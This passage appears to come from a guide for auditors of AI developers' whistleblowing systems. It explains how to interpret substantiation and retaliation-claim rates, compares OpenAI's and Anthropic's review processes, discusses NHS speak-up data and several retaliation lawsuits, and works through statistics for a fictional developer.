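A company's investigators, like the prosecutors in the laboratory experiment, may stop looking hard if most reports lead nowhere. A developer could respond by protecting only people who bring proof, but this would make employees more afraid to report. OpenAI protects anyone with a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, and excludes only people who knowingly make false or misleading reports. This broader protection is better for AI safety, where early warnings are valuable, as long as the company hires enough investigators to handle the weaker reports.

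### Why "true or false" fits AI safety concerns badly

Many AI safety concerns are forecasts, whereas an allegation that someone falsified an expense claim is about a past event that an investigator can usually confirm or rule out. Suppose an engineer thinks a launch has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, while her colleagues put the chance at 0.1%. The launch goes ahead and causes no serious harm. That outcome had a 95% chance if she was right and a 99.9% chance if they were, so it is almost no evidence of whose estimate was better. A handler who closed her report as "unsubstantiated" because the launch went well would be making a mistake.

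Other concerns are about whether a risk is worth taking. People may agree on the test results but disagree on whether to launch. An investigator can establish who made the decision and what they knew, but cannot find the decision true or false.

A concern can also be wrong and still make the developer safer. Suppose the engineer reports that a safety test missed a dangerous ability. The team reruns the test and finds that the model lacks the ability, but it discovers and fixes a different flaw in the test.

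### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI and Anthropic approach this problem differently. The table compares OpenAI's review of AI safety concerns with the process in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for reports of noncompliance with that policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Potential noncompliance with the RSP |
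| Main question | Are the right people deciding, with sufficient information? | Is the alleged noncompliance substantiated? |
| Who handles it | Compliance, with subject-matter experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer by default |
| Possible results | The decision had appropriate involvement, or the concern goes to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee | Corrective action if substantiated |
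| What the board hears | Concerns escalated to its safety committee | Quarterly updates on reports, substantiated or not |

OpenAI's review process suits concerns about conduct that breaks no rule, and the policy accepts that people may still disagree in good faith at the end. A substantiation rate for these concerns would mean little, because the review is not a formal investigation and can close without settling whether the person who raised the concern was right. AIWI found that the policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company.

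Anthropic's process gives a clearer answer, but reports can be judged true or false only because they address a narrow question, whether the company complied with its RSP. An employee who thinks the RSP itself allows too much risk has no noncompliance to report. The policy also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", so a missed goal might not count as a breach. Anthropic's board should hear even about reports that the company rejected, and the company commits to notifying it promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk.

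At both companies, the people who review a concern may not be independent of the decision it challenges. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions and also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so if someone reports that a launch broke the policy, the officer could end up judging his or her own decision. Anthropic has partial safeguards. Staff can send a report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and a board member also receives it if it concerns the officer's own conduct. But a report about a launch may not mention the officer, in which case it might not go to the board member. At OpenAI, the experts who review a concern could have worked on the decision in question, and the company's policy describes a check for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases but not in safety reviews.

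The two companies treat deliberate breaches more similarly, since OpenAI investigates them as misconduct. A fairer comparison would be between OpenAI's rate for those cases and Anthropic's rate for RSP reports. Anthropic's rate would still include unintentional breaches, which OpenAI could handle through its safety review instead.

Anthropic (2026) also lets employees make informal inquiries, which do not count as reports. If these inquiries clear up misunderstandings, fewer mistaken reports will reach the formal process and the substantiation rate will be higher. That would save time, but an auditor should also ask for the number of inquiries.

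### Outcome codes that fit

A developer can keep "substantiated" for allegations that someone broke a rule and use more informative codes for AI safety concerns. Five should be enough:

| Code | When to use it | What the file should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Breach found | Someone broke a law, a policy or a public commitment | The rule, the evidence and the correction |
| No breach, but action taken | Nobody broke a rule, but the concern led to a change | The change and proof that someone made it |
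| Decision reconsidered and kept | The decision-makers looked again and found that the concern did not change their view of the risk | The new evidence considered and the reasons |
| Risk accepted | They agreed that the risk was real and went ahead anyway | Who accepted it, when, and any conditions |
| Insufficient information | The reviewers could not decide | What was missing and how they tried to get it |

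The handler should use the first code that applies and record any action separately, because a finding does not always lead to action. Even in ordinary workplace cases, NAVEX found that 13.7% of substantiated reports in 2025 ended in no action, rising to 35.9% at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees.

The line between "decision reconsidered and kept" and "risk accepted" will cause the most arguments, because a manager may prefer to call the concern mistaken rather than sign for a risk. The developer should therefore ask the decision-maker to write down whether the reported risk is real and roughly how large it is. It also matters who signs, because a board may be content for a team leader to accept the risk of an occasional rude answer, but not the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon.

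Suppose the fictional developer recodes its four closed safety concerns. The substantiated one becomes "breach found". In the second, the team improved a test though nobody had broken a rule. In the third, the launch committee reconsidered its decision and kept it. In the fourth, a vice president accepted the risk. The old rate was 25%, but two of the four concerns (50%) led to a change. The new figure is no more precise than the old one, with an interval of about 15% to 85%. The main benefit is that the board can now see that a vice president accepted a risk, and ask whether that person had the authority.

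Handlers could still record "decision reconsidered and kept" for a concern they ignored. If the file contains no new analysis and no sign that the decision-makers read the report, the auditor should treat the concern as unanswered.

### Having independent readers decide again

An auditor can test the quality of the decisions by having people who took no part in them review the closed files. If there are 30 closed cases, the reviewers can read them all. At a larger developer, they should read every AI safety concern and a random sample of the rest, plus extra rejected reports if the auditor is mainly worried that some were wrongly dismissed.

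The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor removes the original outcome from each file, along with any details that could identify the reporter.
2. Two readers, who do not answer to the compliance team, decide each case separately under the developer's written standard. For safety concerns, at least one should understand the technical work.
3. The auditor compares their decisions with each other and with the original ones.
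4. The readers discuss the cases on which they differed and record why.

Suppose one reader's decisions on the fictional developer's files come out like this:

| | Reader upholds | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer upheld (12) | 10 | 2 |
| Developer rejected (18) | 5 | 13 |

They agree on 23 of the 30 cases, or 77%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. The developer upheld 40% of the cases and the reader 50%, so if both had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed 50% of the time (40% × 50% + 60% × 50%). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

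**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.77 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Whether an agreement score of 0.53 is good depends on how well the two readers agree with each other. If they also reach only about 0.55, the cases are hard or the standard is unclear, and the developer should rewrite the standard before blaming its investigators. If they reach 0.9, the problem is more likely to be the original decisions.

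The direction of the disagreements can also indicate bias. The reader would have upheld five reports that the developer rejected, and rejected two that it upheld. This is weak evidence of bias against reporters, because a split at least as uneven would occur about 45% of the time if errors were equally likely in both directions. If all seven had been wrongly rejected reports, chance would be a poor explanation. The auditor should still examine the five cases, because if several of them accuse the same senior leader, the developer may have protected that person.

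The same method works with the five outcome codes, and it would supplement the outside reviews that AI developers already plan. Anthropic, for example, commits to a third-party review of its RSP compliance about once a year, but limits it to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that someone investigated and documented every report without checking whether the conclusions were correct.

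Readers can judge only what is in the file, so if an investigator never interviewed the colleague who saw the test result, every reader may agree on the wrong answer. Readers should therefore also note which other witnesses or documents they would have wanted. For a handful of cases, the auditor should interview those witnesses and obtain those documents.

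## Reading retaliation claims

The fictional developer's one retaliation claim came from one of its 20 named reporters, a rate of 5%:

**retaliation claim rate = named reporters who claimed retaliation ÷ named reporters × 100**

The 95% interval for the rate of retaliation claims runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If the one reporter who claimed retaliation had kept quiet, the rate would have been zero, but the interval would still have reached 17%.

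Dividing by all 36 reports would lower the rate to 3% by including the 16 anonymous reporters, who are harder to punish and cannot easily complain of punishment without giving their names. An auditor should leave them out of the denominator but still ask whether any of them faced retaliation. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata behind reports to its anonymous line, but colleagues may still guess who wrote a report if only three people ran the test it describes.

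### The steps to a claim

Several things have to happen before a claim appears in a developer's figures:

1. Someone at the company learns or guesses who made the report.
2. The reporter suffers a setback, such as a poor rating, a lost project or dismissal.
3. She connects the setback with her report. This is hard if her manager gives another reason, or if the setback is a promotion that never came.
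4. She trusts the same organisation with a second complaint, although she believes it punished her for the first.
5. Whoever hears the complaint logs it as a retaliation claim.

Suppose managers punished 4 of the 20 named reporters, three of the four suspected the reason, and each of those three had a one-in-three chance of complaining. The developer would expect one claim, which is what it logged. But it would have about a 30% chance (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) of logging none, even though managers had punished a fifth of its named reporters.

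If staff came to trust the system more and each of the three had a two-in-three chance of complaining, the expected number of claims would double even if managers behaved the same way. NAVEX found that retaliation claims rose from 0.96% of all reports in 2022 to 1.20% in 2025, but its data cannot show whether managers retaliated more or reporters became more willing to complain. NAVEX warns boards that few claims do not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation.

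NAVEX also gives a median of 3.23% for retaliation's share of an organisation's reports. This is an unsuitable benchmark for a developer with no retaliation claims, because NAVEX's medians for individual subjects seem to leave out organisations with no reports on that subject. Political activity, for instance, made up 0.03% of 2.37 million reports, or roughly 700 reports across 4,052 organisations. Most organisations must have had none, so including them would make the median zero, but NAVEX gives 0.79%.

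### How the definition changes the count

OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone used their rights under its policy, or taken to discourage people from raising concerns. The definition includes subtle treatment, such as a pattern of intentionally isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

The exclusion for honest feedback is sensible, because without it an employee who expected a bad review could try to block it by making a report first. But the dispute is usually about whether the feedback was honest. A complaint about a poor rating never becomes a claim if the person at intake applies the exclusion, but it counts as a claim, possibly an unsubstantiated one, if the investigator applies it after looking at the evidence. An auditor should ask who applies the exclusion and read the complaints that intake turned away.

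Anthropic's reporting policy lists false accusations of poor performance as possible retaliation, so a reporter who disputes a rating has a clear basis for a claim. The company's HR department, the People Team, handles these claims. HR has the ratings and pay records an investigator needs, but it may also have advised the manager on the rating or dismissal that the reporter is challenging. The claims could also stay in HR's records and never reach the speak-up log, as happened at the fictional developer.

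Suppose three more of the fictional developer's named reporters had mentioned bad experiences to a case handler. The table counts all four people under three rules to show how much the wording matters.

| What the reporter described | Exclude performance matters at intake | Also count allegedly false criticism | Count whatever the reporter perceives as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager took away her project because of her report (the logged claim) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
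| His manager gave him a poor rating that he calls false and vindictive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colleagues stopped inviting her to meetings after she reported, though she never used the word "retaliation" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| He missed a promotion and suspects that his report was the reason, but made no formal complaint | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Claims per named reporter** | **5%** | **10%** | **20%** |

Every column covers the same staff experiences, so a developer that moves to a broader rule should recalculate earlier years. Otherwise, the change of rule will look to the board like a fourfold rise in retaliation.

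The definition also determines who can make a claim. OpenAI protects people who take part in an investigation, refuse to take part in misconduct or help a colleague raise a concern. A witness who claimed retaliation would be counted in the numerator of the claim rate but not in the denominator, which includes only named reporters. The simplest solution is to report witnesses' claims on a separate line.

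### Why organisations uphold so few claims

NAVEX's customers upheld 16% of retaliation claims in 2025, the lowest rate among NAVEX's 24 report types. The rate has stayed between 16% and 18% since 2022.

NAVEX compares the 16%, which is a pooled rate, with its overall median rate of 44%. Weighting each report type's rate by its share of reports gives a pooled rate of roughly 52% for all subjects, so the gap is wider when both rates are pooled.

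One possible explanation is that motive is hard to prove. NAVEX's rates for related workplace complaints fit this fairly well.

| Type of report | Upheld in 2025 | What the investigator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace civility | 48% | Someone was abusive or disrespectful |
| Harassment | 45% | Someone behaved offensively, in a way linked to a characteristic such as race or sex |
| Discrimination | 32% | Someone made a decision against an employee because of such a characteristic |
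| Retaliation | 16% | Someone acted against an employee because of a report |

Substantiation rates are lowest for discrimination and retaliation, where the investigator has to work out why someone made a decision. A witness can confirm that a manager shouted, but only the manager knows why he gave a low rating. However, organisations uphold discrimination complaints twice as often as retaliation claims, so the difficulty of proving motive probably doesn't fully explain the low rate for retaliation. The comparison is imperfect because NAVEX's discrimination category includes requests for religious or disability adjustments.

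Weak claims may account for part of the difference. Some employees who expect to lose their jobs may claim retaliation to protect themselves, and others may sincerely blame their report for a setback that had another cause. Anonymity does not explain the difference. It makes reports harder to investigate, but retaliation claims were anonymous less often than discrimination complaints (31% compared with 40%).

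Investigators may also be too close to management. A retaliation claim usually accuses a manager, and the investigator may work with that manager or report to the same executive. At OpenAI, the investigator agrees on the outcome with a manager, so an auditor should check that that manager is neither the accused nor someone who approved the disputed decision.

NAVEX's data cannot show how much each explanation contributes. The substantiation rate would be 16% if 16% of claims were true and investigators recognised all of them. It would also be 16% if 40% of claims were true and investigators confirmed two in five of those, in which case organisations would be rejecting more true claims than they upheld.

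A single developer will rarely have enough claims to compare with the benchmark. If it rejected all of its last 10, that could be bias, but an organisation with an underlying substantiation rate of 16% would also reject 10 out of 10 about 17% of the time. The case files are more informative. If an investigator interviewed only the reporter and the manager, and they disagreed, "unsubstantiated" means the investigator could not tell whether retaliation had occurred. A better file would include the manager's messages and earlier drafts of the rating, and show how colleagues with similar records were treated.

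### What England's guardians count

The English health service has a much larger and more open record of retaliation claims than any AI developer. More than 1,500 Freedom to Speak Up guardians hear its workers' concerns in confidence and record every case in which a worker describes "detriment", meaning worse treatment for speaking up. *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026), from the National Guardian's Office, gives the national totals and the answers to a question guardians asked workers who had come to them.

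| Year | Cases | Cases involving detriment | Share | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 361 | 5.1% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 544 | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 856 | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 1,285 | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 1,106 | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 1,104 | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Since 2017/18 the number of detriment cases has tripled while their share has fallen by more than 40%. People could therefore use the same data to praise or criticise the system, depending on which figure they quoted.

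The guardians' counting rule is broader than a typical company's. According to NHS England's guide for organisations that submit the figures, *Freedom to Speak Up data collection*, a case counts as detriment if the worker perceives it that way, even if they never use a word like "retaliation". Detriment can include being ostracised, getting unfavourable shifts or missing out on promotion, and it covers failures to act as well as deliberate acts.

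The 2.9% describes the problems workers bring to guardians, not the share of reporters who suffered for speaking up. If a nurse complained to her manager, lost her preferred shifts and then went to a guardian, the guardian would record a detriment case, although her original complaint might never have been a guardian case. A worker who raised a concern with a guardian, suffered for it and never came back would appear only as an ordinary case. The figure therefore misses people who have lost trust in guardians, much as a company's log does.

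For the same reason, the 2.9% is not comparable with the fictional developer's 5%. Dividing the developer's one claim by the total of its claims and reports is closer to the guardians' method, and gives 1 in 37, or 2.7%. The match with 2.9% means little, because the interval around the 2.7% runs from about 0.1% to 14%.

Guardians ask reporters whether they would speak up again, which comes closer to asking directly about their experience. In 2025/26, 10,387 people answered, equivalent to about 28% of cases. The share who said "no" has stayed at about 3% since 2019/20, but the share who said they did not know rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. So a smaller share are sure they would speak up again, even though the share of cases involving detriment is at its lowest. People with bad experiences may also be less likely to give feedback, which would make the answers look too positive.

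Staff in general are not very confident about speaking up either. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026) summarises the 2025 staff survey, in which 61.5% of health service staff said they felt safe raising any concern and 47.6% believed their organisation would act on it. A low detriment share can therefore coexist with considerable doubt about speaking up.

An AI developer could easily copy both the perception rule and the follow-up question. If it had only 20 named reporters, it could ask all of them whether they would report again. If 15 said yes, the 95% confidence interval for that 75% would be about 53% to 89%, but the other five reporters' reasons would be more useful to a board than the percentage. Someone outside the compliance team should ask the question, since reporters may be reluctant to criticise the people who handled their case.

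The 2025/26 figures may be the last in the national series. The National Guardian's Office was due to close in June 2026, and NHS England, which now collects the data, says it will not publish them centrally.

### How to test a claim

A person's belief that they were retaliated against is enough to count a claim but not to uphold it. To decide whether retaliation happened, an investigator needs to answer five questions, which are also central to many legal cases.

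| Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Did the employee make a report that the policy or law protects? | The report itself, or an objection in a launch review or chat thread |
| Did the people behind the decision know about it? | Access to the case file, messages, and who attended which meetings |
| Did the company do something that harmed her? | Changes in rating, pay, duties, access to computing power or employment |
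| Did her report contribute to the decision? | Timing, hostile remarks, and explanations that change |
| Would the company have done the same anyway? | Criticism written before the report, and how it treated similar colleagues |

When checking who knew about the report, the investigator should look beyond the person who signed the decision. A vice president who has never heard of the report might dismiss the engineer who made it on the advice of a director who knows about it.

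The standard for the last two questions can decide the case. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law, protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud. Under that law and California's general whistleblower law, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An internal investigator who asks whether the report was the main reason will reject some claims that a court could uphold.

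Suppose an engineer reports a weak safety test on 3 June, and on 20 June her manager rates her below expectations. The 17-day gap is suspicious but proves little, because safety concerns and performance problems can both surface around a launch. If the manager had written the same criticisms to HR in April, the company would have a good defence. If he had praised her in April and could point to no later mistakes, her claim would be much stronger. The investigator should also compare her rating with her colleagues' ratings. If three engineers missed the same deadline and only the one who made a report got a low rating, the manager needs to explain the difference.

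OpenAI's dispute with the three former employees it accuses of mishandling sensitive information depends largely on how the company treated people who mishandled similar information but had not been outspoken about safety.

### Two disputes that turned on the report

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner Meta for retaliation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he alleges that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that his bosses threatened him for years over his reporting. Meta fired him, citing "poor performance", less than two months after he told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a month after he told the company about a retaliation complaint to the Labor Department.

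If these dates are right, senior people at Meta knew about his reports before the dismissal. The dates are less useful for judging whether Meta would have fired him anyway. Baig says he discovered the security problems in 2021, shortly after joining, so there may be little record of his performance from before he began raising them. An investigator would have to rely more on how Meta treated other managers with similar results.

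The court has not answered that question. On 23 March 2026 a federal magistrate judge dismissed the case without prejudice, which leaves room for another attempt. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules or the elements of fraud. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls. Meta won because of what Baig had reported, so an auditor would be wrong to record the ruling as "no retaliation" or to treat his allegations as proven.

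Satrajit Chatterjee says that Google fired him for challenging a paper it had published on using AI to speed up chip design. Google disputed his claims and asked a California judge to throw them out. The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) reports that the judge refused in a tentative ruling in July 2023, because Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google dismissed him for refusing to take part in breaking the law. The ruling meant that he had alleged enough for the case to continue, but it did not establish that Google had retaliated.

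Both rulings depended on whether the employee had connected his concern to a breach of law, and that connection is often difficult to make for AI safety concerns. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to bypass, and publicly misdescribes the test results. They doubt that an employee fired for telling the government would have had any legal recourse at the time, because California's main whistleblower statute protected only reports of legal violations. California has since passed a law that protects some reports about catastrophic AI risks, but AIWI cautions that reports of certain safety concerns, especially outside California, may still have no legal protection.

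An internal investigation should use a broader test than a court, because a board needs to know whether a manager punished someone for raising an honest safety concern, even if no statute covers that concern. OpenAI's policy covers such concerns, although AIWI notes that the policy does not establish whether employees could enforce its protections in court.

### Claims outside the internal figures

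Someone who believes that her employer has punished her may go elsewhere, and many of those routes bypass the compliance team.

- **Lawsuits** are usually public but can arrive late. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* describes the case of Devin Kim, who says that xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. He sued in June 2026, about nine months later. A search limited to 2025 would have missed his claim.
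- **Complaints to agencies**, such as the US Labor Department, may be known only to the legal department. A dispute can also appear in two places, as Baig's did when he complained to the department and later sued.
- **Arbitration** takes place in private. In a lawsuit covered by HRD's *AI tool exposed years of suppressed pay, Google executive claims*, an executive alleges that Google offered to raise her pay only if she reaffirmed an agreement to arbitrate disputes. She also alleges that a settlement in another case barred Google from enforcing such agreements until the end of August 2026. If so, claims could move between public courts and private hearings because of a change in the rules, and the number of lawsuits would change even if the number of disputes did not.
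- **Settlements** can end a dispute before anyone files it, often with a promise of confidentiality.
- **Silent departures** leave no claim at all. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, according to AIWI. OpenAI later apologised and promised not to enforce such terms, but a former employee who had signed would have had a strong reason to keep any grievance private.

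Retaliation against contractors may be especially easy to miss, because a company can decline to renew their contracts. In the National Guardian's Office review of temporary health workers, some feared losing future shifts or placements if they spoke up.

Many disputes also involve people who never used the hotline. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) publicises a Google DeepMind engineer's claim that the company dismissed them unlawfully. Foxglove, which campaigns in support of the engineer, says the engineer had used internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's work with military forces. A log of hotline and web reports would not include these concerns or the person who raised them.

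AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Staff who report internally can therefore still end up in legal disputes with the company, but the figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator. If 90% of whistleblowers report internally, they would account for 90% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

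### Reconciling the sources

The auditor aims to produce a single list of people who say the company punished them for raising a concern, naming each person once. She should ask for records from HR, the legal department and whoever conducts exit interviews, then search court records and news coverage herself. Some files will be confidential or legally privileged, but the legal department can still give her the number of disputes, their dates and whether each involved an allegation of retaliation. She should state in her findings which files she could not read.

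Suppose a search of this kind at the fictional developer finds the following. Letters stand for people.

| Source | Entries | People | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR log | 1 | A | 1 |
| Lawsuits | 1 | B | 1 |
| Agency complaints | 2 | B, C | 1 |
| Arbitration | 1 | D | 1 |
| Settlements | 2 | C, E | 1 |
| Exit interviews | 2 | A, F | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | | **6** |

The developer itself counted one claim. The entries add up to nine, but they come from six people, because A, B and C each appear twice.

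Dividing six by the 20 named reporters gives 30%, which is also wrong unless all six are among the 20. Suppose A, C and F made named reports during the year, while B, D and E had objected in launch reviews or told a manager. The claim rate for named reporters is then 3 out of 20, or 15%, with an interval of about 3% to 38%. The other three belong on a separate line, outside this rate, because nobody knows how many staff raised concerns in those ways. They are still evidence that the developer's log omits concerns serious enough to end in a legal dispute.

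The auditor should assign each retaliation claim to the year of the original report. Otherwise a lawsuit from someone who reported two years ago would be counted in this year's rate. The auditor should also update each year's rate as later claims arrive, so the 5% that the developer calculates at year-end is provisional.

The list should also record whether each claim is still open, was dismissed on a legal point, was settled, or was decided on the evidence. Settlements should have their own category, because a company may pay to end a weak claim or to keep a strong one out of court. The size of a payment is also a poor measure of the harm. AIWI describes a former Tesla employee, Lukasz Krupski, who won two legal cases after reporting safety concerns but received about £10,000 and was still out of work.

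Finally, the auditor should compare the list with the developer's own investigations. If HR rejected C's complaint as unsubstantiated and the legal department then paid to settle it, she should read both files. The settlement may have been a cheap way to avoid a lawsuit, or the company's lawyers may have found evidence that HR missed. The list will still omit people who left without telling anyone about retaliation. To judge whether there are likely to be many of them, she would have to compare reporters' later careers with those of similar colleagues.

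## Following reporters' later ratings, pay and departures

Ten of the fictional developer's 40 named reporters, or 25%, left within 12 months of reporting. People leave AI developers for many reasons, so to interpret that figure an auditor has to estimate how many would have left anyway. The best guide is the departure rate over the same months among similar colleagues who had not reported anything.

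The comparison can also reveal harm that nobody has complained about. An engineer who receives a smaller share grant than her peers usually can't see theirs, so she has no reason to complain. Even when the harm is plain, the organisation may do nothing about it. Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection new research shows* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 1,300 whistleblowing cases in 33 organisations, 29 of them public bodies. More than half of the public interest whistleblowers who suffered serious repercussions received no remedy.

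### Choosing the comparison group

The auditor can build the comparison in five steps:

1. List every named reporter, with the date on which that person first raised the concern. List witnesses separately, because they did not choose to come forward.
2. For each person, find about five colleagues who worked at the developer on that date and had not made a report or given evidence. They should match on role, level, length of service, team and last rating before the concern.
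3. Give those colleagues the same starting date as the reporter, so that the same pay rounds and reorganisations affect everyone.
4. Record ratings, pay, equity grants, promotions and reassignments for the period before the starting date. Record them again, along with departures, after 6, 12 and 24 months.
5. Compare the reporters with their matched colleagues at each point.

She should write down the matching rules before she sees any outcomes. Otherwise she could unintentionally pick colleagues who make the gap larger or smaller.

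A difference in length of service between reporters and their matches is easy to neglect and can create a gap in outcomes by itself. The US Government Accountability Office's *Office of Special Counsel Should Require Information on the Probationary Status* (2020) reports that federal agencies dismissed 1.1% of probationary employees and 0.3% of permanent employees in fiscal year 2018. If most reporters were new and most of their matches were not, the reporters would look mistreated even if their reports had no effect on how managers treated them.

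Five matches per reporter is a practical number. In the example below, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points with one match per reporter, 14 with five, and still almost 14 with ten, because by then nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of reporters.

Each outcome has its own weaknesses:

| Outcome | What to compare | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Change since the last rating before the concern | The manager whom the report accused may have written it |
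| Pay | Percentage rise at the next pay round | Rises often follow ratings, so the two are not separate evidence |
| Equity | Size of new grants, and shares lost on leaving | Grants may depend on hiring date |
| Promotion | Share promoted among those eligible | Few people are eligible in any year |
| Reassignment | Loss of projects, staff or computing power | HR systems may not record it |
| Departure | Dismissals and resignations, counted separately | Some people resign because they expect dismissal |

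The US Labor Department's *What Is Retaliation?* has a longer list of retaliatory acts, including leaving someone out of training meetings in a way that affects promotion. An auditor would have to look for that in calendars or ask the reporter.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already advises employers to make a rough version of this comparison. Its guidance, *Handling internal discrimination complaints about performance evaluations*, suggests looking at ratings across the complainant's work group. If people who have filed complaints generally get lower ratings, the employer should find out whether those ratings are justified.

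### Ten departures out of 40

Suppose the auditor has found 200 matched colleagues for the 40 reporters and has followed everyone for a full 12 months.

| Group | People | Left within 12 months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reporters | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Matched colleagues | 200 | 24 | 12% |

The gap is 13 percentage points. At their colleagues' rate, about five reporters would have left instead of ten. An approximate 95% interval for the gap is:

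**gap ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200)**

This gives 13 ± 14 points, or about -1 to 27 points. The data are therefore compatible both with no difference and with reporters leaving at three times their colleagues' rate.

If the 34 departures had fallen at random among the 240 people, 10 or more of them would have been reporters only about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to read the ten reporters' files, even though the interval for the gap just includes zero. It is not enough evidence to tell a board that managers are driving reporters out.

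A larger group would give a clearer answer. Statisticians usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For true departure rates of 25% and 12%, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about 76 reporters with five matches each. An auditor who required the interval above to exclude zero would need nearly 100.

With 40 reporters, the developer has only about a one-in-two chance of detecting such a gap. The chance would reach four in five if the true gap were about 19 points, with 31% of reporters leaving. At this year's pace of 20 named reporters, collecting 76 would take nearly four years, and following the last of them would take another year.

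### Working with fewer reporters

Few developers will have 76 named reporters, so most auditors will be working with a small group. They can pool several years, as the example does, but pooling can hide a change. If a new head of research arrived halfway through and seven of the ten departures came after that, the overall 25% would not be accurate for either period. The auditor should show each year's counts next to the total.

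She can also combine outcomes. Suppose she decides in advance to count anyone who left, received a lower rating or lost a project within 12 months. She counts 18 of the 40 reporters (45%) and 50 of the 200 colleagues (25%). The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 37.

A combined measure also covers reporters who leave before receiving a 12-month rating. If the worst-treated reporters have resigned, the other 30 may have normal ratings, and a table of ratings alone would look reassuring.

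Testing every outcome separately and reporting the worst one makes a false positive more likely. Six outcomes at three dates make 18 comparisons. If reporters fared no differently from anyone else and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level about 60% of the time. In practice the comparisons overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The auditor should name one main outcome beforehand and treat the rest as leads to investigate.

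With ten departures, the auditor can also review every case by hand. The main risk is hindsight, because a reader who knows that someone made a report will tend to see signs of punishment throughout the file. To reduce this bias, she can mix the ten files with those of ten matched colleagues who also left, remove any mention of reports, and ask an independent reader whether the documents explain each departure. If the reader finds no adequate explanation for the departures of six reporters and two colleagues, the numbers are still small, but the auditor knows which six reporters' cases to investigate through interviews.

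Ratings also deserve individual attention. *Email to Supervisor Re* (2013), a note by the law firm Seyfarth about an employee who blows the whistle just before her annual review, advises against letting a supervisor she has accused deliver the review. An auditor can check the file to see who delivered a reporter's review.

### Other reasons why reporters might fare worse

Even a large, precise gap would not prove retaliation. Four other explanations are common, and each calls for a different comparison.

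| Explanation | Comparison that helps to test it |
|---|---|
| People already in difficulty report more | Reporters' and colleagues' ratings and pay before the concern |
| Disillusioned people leave freely | Ratings and pay before each resignation, and departures among witnesses |
| Managers knew before anyone logged the report | Outcomes counted from the first time the person raised the concern |
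| The reporter's whole team suffered | Matched colleagues inside and outside the team, shown separately |

**People already in difficulty.** An employee who expects a bad review might make a report to protect herself. The auditor can allow for this by comparing changes instead of levels:

**extra change = (reporters after − reporters before) − (colleagues after − colleagues before)**

Suppose the reporters' average rating fell from 3.6 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, while their colleagues' fell from 3.6 to 3.5. The reporters' average fell by 0.4 points more. But if it had already dropped from 3.9 to 3.6 the year before, the later fall may be a continuation of that decline, so the auditor needs at least two earlier ratings. Comparing changes does not work for departures, because everyone in the comparison still worked there on the starting date and so had no earlier departures to compare. The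 auditor has to match reporters with colleagues who had similar earlier ratings instead.

Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave this explanation when GAO examined the department in 2018. GAO had followed 129 employees who, between 2010 and 2014, reported misconduct under their own names to the Office of Special Counsel, an outside agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

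| Share who received a disciplinary action | Year before report | Year of report | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reporters | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Rest of VA | 1% | 1% | 1% |

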